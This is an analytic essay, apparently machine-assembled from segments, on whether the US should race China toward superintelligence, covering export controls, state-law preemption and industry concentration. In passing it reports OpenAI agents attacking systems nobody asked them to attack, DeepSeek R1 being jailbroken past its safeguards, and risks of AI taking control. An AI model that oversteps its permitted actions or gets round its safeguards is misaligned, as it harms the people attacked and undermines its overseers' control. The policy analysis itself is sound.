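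Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. China has several hundred warheads, so a country that wanted to impose its will on China would need to be confident that almost none of them could reach it. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, lists some ways AI might provide that confidence. It might find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or greatly improve missile defence. Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures to such methods. A government that feared for its mobile launchers could build more of them, move them more often and set out decoys, and an attacker that missed only a few launchers might lose several cities.

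The Institute for Law & AI concludes, awkwardly for both sides, that the winner of the race won't rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AI undermines deterrence, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins.

Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People before modern medicine could hardly have imagined viruses, but viruses were just as dangerous then. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise leaves open the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system. It is hard to base a policy on what a mind far better than one's own might invent, even though such an invention is hard to rule out.

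Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on drone manufacture. A country three years behind, he writes, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison doesn't account for the possibility that the country behind already has weapons that could destroy its rival's cities.

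A large advantage therefore looks plausible if AI keeps speeding up AI research, but a decisive one would also require a way around nuclear deterrence. Supporters of an American lead can fall back on the claim that it would bring a large advantage. *2028* objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage instead. This position is easier to defend, but it justifies taking fewer risks, because a country that loses ground in a continuing contest can try to regain it.

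### Can the United States keep its lead?

Estimates of the American lead depend on how people measure it. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, estimated that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May Anthropic estimated a lead of "at least several months" and warned that such figures are uncertain.

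Scores can make the gap look smaller. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 used a public ranking in which people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The leading American model scored 9.3% higher than the leading Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% higher in February 2025. Those scores are old for this field, and people choosing between two short answers may not notice which model could finish a week of programming. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because a seven-month lag means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster.

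Aschenbrenner feared that the United States would lose its lead through leaks. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would reach the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless the labs improved their security. That period ended in June 2026. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have taken a good deal, though by a more public route than he had in mind. It says they open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic's models are among those being copied, so it has good information about the practice but also a reason to complain.

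The main American policy for keeping the lead is the *export control*, which requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets performance limits above which a company must apply for a licence to sell a chip to a Chinese customer. The bureau may apply a presumption of denial, which means it refuses most applications, or it may judge each one on its merits.

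The government introduced the current system in October 2022 and tightened it a year later. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the government changed the performance limits, made companies give notice before exporting some chips just below them, and tried to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign offices. A company headquartered in China now needed a licence even for chips delivered elsewhere.

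In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. Among other conditions set out in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to customers for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely. In May the bureau reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies in other countries still needed licences, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces to November 2023.

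None of this did much to stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad. A developer could train a model over the internet, using chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by a company from a third country. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

The rule of November 16, 2026 targets such arrangements. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sellers also need new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will pass them on. The rule took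 effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must also investigate whether someone in a restricted country owns or controls their customers. The rule therefore depends on businesses thoroughly investigating their own paying customers, and a determined buyer can set up another shell company.

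The controls have probably kept China short of compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Executives at Chinese labs also say the chip shortage is a main constraint. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed within about a year of the American ones.

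Anthropic attributes this to distillation, rented chips and smuggling. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic thinks closing these routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese researchers have kept up mainly by using their chips more efficiently, closing the routes will achieve less. If the gap stays near seven months over the next year or so under a well-enforced November rule, that would be some evidence against Anthropic's explanation.

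The lead is harder to protect over a longer period. Chinese companies are building their own chips, which Bessent considers "probably many years behind", and the controls give them a captive market. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The argument can still hold, because a lead only has to last until someone builds superintelligence, but it is strongest if that happens soon.

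### What an authoritarian winner might do

China already uses AI for repression. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app was linked to a system that flagged people for investigation for reasons that included using too much electricity or going in and out by the back door.

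Facial recognition also seems to help the Chinese government keep order. In the 2023 paper *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and three other economists matched government purchases of the technology with records of local unrest. Local authorities bought more of it after protests, and later protests were smaller or rarer in places that had more of it.

The objection is that the Xinjiang surveillance system didn't need a frontier model. It depended on cameras, databases, checkpoints and a great many officers who entered information by hand. Keeping the best chips out of China wouldn't remove them. A government that represses its own people also may not want, or be able, to run other countries.

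Anthropic replies that the need for so many officers has limited this kind of rule, and that powerful AI may remove the limit. Stead and Hobbs similarly fear that AI could free rulers from relying on their generals and officials. The Chinese government also sells surveillance technology abroad, and Anthropic says this has helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

*2028* also claims that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common trick was used to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But American labs have also had serious failures. Amodei describes a group of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and says that milder incidents have happened at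 other labs, including Anthropic.

There is good evidence that the Chinese government would use better AI to tighten its control at home. How it would use power over the rest of the world is much less certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state has reason to fear any opponent with a decisive advantage, whatever that opponent's intentions, because the state could no longer defend itself if those intentions changed. This is a good argument against letting China get that far ahead, but Chinese leaders can make the same argument about the United States.

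### Would the winner stay democratic?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a seemingly decisive weapon, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In those four years it didn't conquer the Soviet Union, and it kept holding elections at home, which is somewhat reassuring. But a president can't use an atomic bomb to read citizens' messages or to replace soldiers who refuse an order. Superintelligence could be used for both, so American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how a country would behave with a monopoly on it.

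Aschenbrenner's plan relies heavily on the American government behaving well. According to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over the leading labs, which would give the executive branch both the technology and the secrecy of a weapons programme. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home as well as defeat them abroad.

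Amodei acknowledges that danger and wants laws against it. He would have courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country. He would stop the government from buying bulk data about Americans that it could analyse with AI. He would also give people facing government action, such as a prosecution, a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's.

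These measures would help, but they are still proposals, and Congress would have to pass them before the government had a superintelligence it could use against its critics. A legal limit on AI also works only if someone can find out when officials break it and make them stop.

The AI itself might provide another check. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney suggests that a superintelligence unwilling to help its host country disempower other nations would do much to prevent a decisive advantage. An AI could presumably also refuse to help a government disempower its own citizens. But somebody would have to train it to refuse, and leaders who wanted obedience would have strong reason not to.

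Supporters of an American lead can fairly reply that an imperfect democracy is still a safer choice than a one-party state. Americans can use courts, a free press and elections to resist a concentration of power, while Chinese citizens have very little to resist it with. This is a reason to prefer an American victory, but it doesn't show that American democracy would survive one. If the chance of survival is only moderate, an American victory is worth correspondingly less.

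### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. For part of their paper, they grant that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that other countries are racing. Their main objection is that a race could end in catastrophe in several separate ways. AI systems with the wrong goals could take control, or people could misuse systems that worked perfectly. A country that expected to lose could start a war. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until institutions broke down. People could also gradually hand over decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so, until they had no real control left. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others.

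Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's October 2026 paper describes the "triple risk" of a race as losing, war and loss of control. People who favour racing pay the least attention to losing. At most one country can win, and if an American sprint persuaded China to sprint too, the United States might lose to a competitor it had created.

The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can count missiles in satellite photographs but can't measure AI capability that way, so two rivals could each believe they would win. A government might also attack because it expected to be helpless later. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence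 as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. They think the risk would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

This is a serious problem for the argument about democracies, because its first two premises make war more likely if Chinese leaders believe them. The more convincingly Americans show that they will soon have a permanent and decisive advantage, the stronger China's reason to stop them while it still can. Sarah Kreps, in the same Perry World House volume as Fearon, thinks the main danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. If she is right, getting through that period quickly might be safer, but a rival that feared the result could see a faster programme as a reason to act sooner.

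Rendall and his co-authors consider loss of control the worst risk, and if control failed, it would hardly matter which country had built the system. A race rewards whoever skips safety checks, and secrecy would also make it harder for the two countries to share what they learned about safety. The paper quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

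An obvious objection to holding back alone is that it may give a rival the lead. A government that paused its own labs couldn't make its rival pause, and it might then face a more reckless country with a stronger AI. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead makes caution possible, because the leader can "cash in" some of it for more safety work at the critical moment. Anthropic similarly expects a close race to push companies into releasing models too early and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. Armstrong and his colleagues' race model partly supports this view, since a team that is well ahead in the model can take more care.

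Supporters of racing also argue that slowing AI development might slow safety research, an argument Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out fairly. On this view, researchers learn more about dangerous systems by studying powerful ones, and powerful systems can help with the research.

Whether a lead in AI improves safety depends on how the leading country uses it. Trump has declined to use any of the American lead to proceed more cautiously. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner was wrong to assume that the government would make safety an important goal. They also doubt that China would accept American terms or let the United States disarm it without unacceptable losses.

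Some forms of restraint concede little to a rival. The United States could pay for more safety research and publish the results, since it gains nothing if a Chinese lab loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Amodei now thinks that companies can slow down without losing the American lead. Chip controls could make that easier, because they hold back a rival without requiring American developers to hurry. However, people in Beijing may well see them as another move in a race.

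### Which premises matter most

The argument needs all four of its premises, so it can be much weaker than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all four together only a 41% chance. They probably aren't independent. A very fast intelligence explosion would make winning more valuable, because a decisive advantage would be more likely and even a short lead would decide the outcome. But it would also make it harder to stay democratic, because Congress and the courts would have less time to restrain whoever controlled the result.

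The claim that an authoritarian winner would be much worse is the best supported by evidence, at least on repression. The United States does have a lead, but it has been only months long, and it is too early to know whether the new chip rule will lengthen it. The claim that a democratic winner would stay democratic has less support, and the argument depends on it more than Aschenbrenner acknowledged.

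Most of the case for taking risks depends on whether getting there first would give a country a decisive advantage. If it would, a government could reasonably accept considerable danger to keep China from gaining that advantage, provided that people could control the AI. Without such an advantage, the United States still has good reasons to limit chip sales, protect its labs from theft and try to stay ahead, but much less reason to skip a safety test to finish a few months sooner.

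## Whether competition justifies lighter regulation

Some people in Washington argue that legislatures shouldn't require AI safety tests, though far fewer openly argue for skipping the tests to beat China. The opponents of required tests reason roughly that the United States is in a race with China and that rules slow American developers down. Because Chinese developers face no comparable rules, they argue, each American rule makes a Chinese victory more likely. They think that victory would be worse than anything the rule could prevent, so the United States should regulate lightly, at least until it has won.

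Competition alone doesn't justify lighter regulation. Formula One teams race under detailed technical rules that bind every team. The argument for deregulation works only if the rules fall mainly on one side and slow it down, and whether they do depends on the rule. A law that makes a bank explain why its software rejected a loan applicant doesn't slow a lab training a new model.

Companies have used the argument since well before ChatGPT. In 2018, when senators questioned Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of the site's users, he told them that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test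 their most powerful models before releasing them. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and cautioned European governments against working with authoritarian regimes. He also said that heavy rules would unfairly benefit established companies. This separate argument would hold even if China had no AI industry, because large companies can pay for compliance more easily than start-ups can.

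A month later, companies sent the government their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, quotes several. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also appealed to American dominance, but partly to ask for more government capacity, including agencies able to quickly assess any powerful AI system.

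The White House used the same reasoning in the *AI Action Plan*, writing that American industry must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep its lead. It told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to review investigations it had opened under Biden.

But the administration also wanted to direct the industry. It planned to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias", and to expand government testing of frontier models for security risks. According to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, the administration was using the race as its main justification for asserting state influence over every layer of AI technology, and so was moving closer to the Chinese model.

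### The attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written many of the country's AI rules. Opponents of those rules turned to *preemption*, a national law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. State officials from both parties objected, and a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years fell apart. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed.

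Three weeks later, the White House turned to funding instead. Its Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and to limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws", but did not explain who would decide which laws were prudent.

Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, as The Markup's *State AI regulation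 is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports.

An executive order can't block state AI laws. Mike Masnick made this point in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), objecting to some news outlets' reports that Trump had blocked them. Congress can override a state law by passing a statute. A president acting alone can tell federal lawyers to sue and agencies to withhold money, within the limits Congress has set.

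In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

Federal pressure may influence state laws even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado's legislators had already amended the act once.

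In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan sought a compromise with a June draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause that would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

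In November Trahan proposed *floor preemption* instead, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. If Congress required companies to report serious accidents within 30 days, a state could still insist on ten days, but it couldn't allow 90. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone has to decide which of two laws is "more protective". That is easy with deadlines but harder when one state requires audits and another makes companies liable for damage.

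As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in Lawfare, predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the election, possibly alongside a federal standard.

A wish for uniformity can't fully explain the ten-year moratorium, which would have removed the patchwork of state laws without putting any national rules in its place. Companies can fairly complain about having to follow fifty different laws, but a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one.

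### Would deregulation help to win?

Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that countries are racing, but disputes that deregulation would make them safer. He calls that belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a temporary increase in speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase. The second is that rules slow developers or raise their costs enough to matter. The third is that being first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

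On whether a lead would last, he cites the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models and the falling cost of catching up. Training a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and about $450,000 by 2022.

Rapid catch-up by Chinese developers weakens the case for deregulation, but it also weakens the case for some rules, so it is a problem for Abiri as well as for his opponents. If Chinese developers can match a dangerous ability within months, an American law that keeps it out of American models may delay the danger only by those months. The delay could still be valuable, since people could use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for a biological attack.

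He is more persuasive about security, because many protective rules barely affect the race. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. A law requiring these checks would make it harder to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help and would cost a frontier AI company almost nothing, so even a government determined to beat China would have no reason to reject it.

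### What rules cost developers

Abiri's best example of an AI rule delaying a product comes from China. The search company Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment. Chinese media blamed the new rules for the delay.

Chinese AI companies face binding rules too. In January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies, and that nobody had asked whether China would do the same. By then, China had regulated generative AI for about a year and a half, requiring developers to submit to security assessments and keep their chatbots in line with "core socialist values". But the Chinese government did soften the rules for the sake of its industry. It dropped a proposal for blanket licensing before the final version, and most leading models later got through the assessment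 process within weeks.

Delaying a product's release also need not slow work on the next one. Baidu could keep training better models while it waited. Suppose an American law added two weeks of testing before each release. Two weeks is about 7% of the average lead of seven months that Epoch AI estimated. If researchers kept working during the tests, the tenth model would still be only two weeks late. A company would fall further behind if the law also stopped it from using a new model in its own research, because each model would start helping to build its successor later.

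Rules can also be expensive, and small companies may suffer most. Abiri cites research on the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. An AI law designed for companies the size of OpenAI could similarly harm a company with ten employees, unless legislators exempted small developers or gave them simpler duties.

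Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies down comes largely from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets selected companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox". Companies in the sandbox got permission to enter the market 40% faster than usual. But a sandbox works partly by letting companies experiment before they meet every requirement, so its success supports flexible rules more than heavy ones.

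Drug reviews also became faster after a 1992 reform let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for them. The median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before the reform to about 9.9 months in the most recent period Abiri cites. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator with deadlines can work quickly, but it doesn't mean that companies would have been slower without any review.

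Two of Abiri's examples look closer to AI. IBM reported that shared standards for recording where data came from cut the time it took to clear outside data by 58%. But adopting a standard voluntarily to save time is different from complying with a law. Abiri also cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, rather than AI, in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help the market grow.

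He makes a stronger point by citing Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. She accepts that privacy rules impose real costs, especially on small companies, but thinks those costs explain much less of the gap with America.

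Abiri therefore has good grounds for saying that the design of a rule matters, but little evidence for the bolder claim that regulation usually speeds up innovation. None of his examples measures how much an AI law delays a frontier company. His opponents have no such measurement either, although they cite the delay as a reason for governments to give up protections. Their case depends mostly on delay, because the cost of a few weeks of testing is probably minor for a company already spending billions on chips.

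### How talk of a race can feed itself

A government can cite its own spending and restrictions as evidence of the race it used to justify them. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe this happening after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. They compared US government texts, articles on the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and public discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, from the months after the release. They examined how people in each source connected physical things, such as chips and data centres, to political stories about sovereignty, scale and openness.

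DeepSeek had trained R1 on the H800, a chip with reduced performance that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export controls. US officials concluded from DeepSeek's success that the controls leaked. A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting them and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Writers on Xinhuanet took DeepSeek's use of the H800 to show that the American blockade had failed and that sanctions only made Chinese companies innovate on their own.

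The public discussions were less about national victory. Reddit users connected the chip to Nvidia's share price, which had just fallen enough to erase almost $600 billion of the company's value in a day. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

Liu and Widder use these differences to describe a loop. Officials say there is a race, and use that claim to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions. They then cite the real effects of these measures as proof of the race. For example, the H800 existed because of American controls. When a Chinese lab did well with it, American officials had a reason for tighter controls, which Chinese officials could present as an attempt to strangle their industry.

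The same loop applies to data centres. Investors and officials believed that better AI required ever more computing power, so they paid for bigger data centres, which then seemed to confirm the belief. DeepSeek's R1 should have raised doubts because it achieved competitive results with much less computing power than people expected. US officials instead argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build. The performance of Chinese models can't really test the policy if a powerful model is a reason to build faster and a weak one would be a sign that building fast works.

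Liu and Widder go too far, though, in concluding that the commentary does not describe a real race. People can use a true claim to justify wasteful spending, and a false alarm can still start a real race. A Reddit user who worries about Nvidia's shares may still believe that the United States and China are racing. Reddit and Zhihu users also aren't typical of either country's public.

Xinhuanet is also an imperfect guide to Chinese official opinion, because state media address several audiences. For that reason, *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) compares the Chinese online edition of the *People's Daily* with its Italian-language one. Chinese officials may describe a blockade differently to their own citizens than to foreigners, and both accounts may differ from what they believe.

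### Who gains from the argument

The AI industry has been eager to describe AI development to officials as a race. An April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell examined technology companies as brokers of US-China policy. A broker in this sense stands between officials and a country they know little about, and can supply both an alarming account of that country and a policy to match.

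Yi-Ling Liu gives examples in an article for Transformer based on that research. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and won large contracts during the same period. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and soon after started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. OpenAI's suggestions for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data.

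The companies may gain protection as well as contracts. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the large AI companies as becoming too strategically important to fail, which could make officials reluctant to break them up or let them go bankrupt.

A company can profit from warning about a race and still be right, but the profit affects how much anyone should learn from the warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that there is a race. If a company would warn about China 90% of the time if there were a race and 80% of the time if there weren't, its warning should raise that person's estimate only to 53%. The same warning from a disinterested expert, who would give it 90% of the time if there were a race and 20% of the time if there weren't, should raise the estimate to 82%.

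The charge of self-interest is more useful for explaining what people want done about the race. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported on a meeting where Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, disagreed and saw a chance to get more of the world using American technology. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers who need chips, while Su's company sells chips. Both invoked American interests, but each took the position that suited their business. So even someone who believes there is a race needs separate evidence for each policy that a company says would help win it.

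Self-interest also doesn't fully explain why some people believe in the AI race. Biden's officials restricted chip exports even though this cost American companies sales, and Nvidia called the controls misguided. Those officials took advice from people with financial interests in AI, but they could also read China's published plans themselves.

Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Abiri teaches at Peking University, a Chinese state institution. Readers can reasonably check these critics' evidence more carefully, but they still need to find a flaw in it before rejecting it.

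## Concentration among AI companies

The companies that warn about a race with China would gain little lasting power from winning it if their customers could easily switch to competitors. How easily customers can switch varies by market, and a chatbot's answer usually depends on at least five: designing chips, manufacturing them, renting them out in data centres, training models on them, and selling products built on those models. Some companies operate in several of these markets, and Google operates in all of them except chip manufacturing.

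### From chips to chatbots

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. In 2025, analysts usually put its share of specialised AI chip sales at 80% to 90%. AMD is its main direct competitor. Google and Amazon design their own chips, mostly for their own data centres, and Huawei leads in China. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on November 17, 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of that came from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, and a company rarely earns that much when its customers have good alternatives. Nvidia's customers lack them partly because programmers have spent nearly two decades writing code for its CUDA software, and that code is slow to move to another company's chips.

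TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes chips for Nvidia and most of its competitors, and produces around 90% of the most advanced ones. Only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC's level, and SMIC in China is trying to reach it without the best equipment. A new plant can cost $20 billion and take years to build. It also needs machines that print extremely fine patterns on silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones. Money alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Intel has spent tens of billions of dollars without catching up with TSMC.

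Cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet, is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of the world market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, by Synergy Research Group's figures. Smaller providers include Oracle, Alibaba and newer companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. The main barrier to entry is the cost of building at a competitive scale. The largest American technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

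OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in frontier models. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and several Chinese developers are some way behind. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A newcomer would need a great deal of compute before it had anything to sell, and would have to compete with richer companies for a small pool of researchers.

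Applications are the easiest part of the industry to enter. Two programmers can build a tool on another company's model in a weekend, and thousands of companies have done something similar. Menlo estimated that start-ups took 63% of business spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% the year before. General chatbots are an exception, because ChatGPT has had far more users than most of its competitors. An application company can also end up competing with its supplier. The maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, has bought access to Anthropic's models while Anthropic sold a programming tool of its own.

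### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Squaring gives extra weight to big companies, so a market split 90 to 10 between two companies scores 8,200, while an even split scores 5,000. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

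For frontier models, Menlo's figures give:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% would add 144 to the index if it all belonged to one company and almost nothing if many tiny ones shared it. The index is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914, about what a market of three or four equal companies would score. Advanced chipmaking scores above 8,000 because of TSMC's share. Cloud computing scores roughly 1,400 to 1,600, which is only moderately concentrated.

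Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has some interest in the result. Its figures for models leave out consumers who pay for ChatGPT. They are also a year old, and Anthropic has grown enormously since then. But only a large error in the shares would bring the index below 1,800.

A more basic problem is that the index treats every company as independent. Google owns part of Anthropic, and counting the two as one company would raise the index for models from 2,770 to 4,450. That would overstate concentration, because Google doesn't run Anthropic and the two compete hard for customers. Still, Google makes money when Anthropic wins one of those customers, which the index doesn't measure.

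### How money ties the companies together

Large cloud companies used to deal with other technology firms mostly through ordinary contracts. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how they now partner with, invest in and buy companies at every stage from chips to software. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, to be run on Nvidia's chips. Much of the investors' money could therefore come back to them as revenue. Amazon and Google are also both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it.

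These deals give the suppliers a stake in whichever developer wins. They can also lock a developer in, because a company that has promised to buy computing for years has to pay for it even if a better chip appears or its sales slow down. Although the deals can help big companies capture small ones, they also help small ones compete. Anthropic could hardly have challenged Google and OpenAI without other companies' data centres, and it buys from three competing clouds, which gives it some room to bargain.

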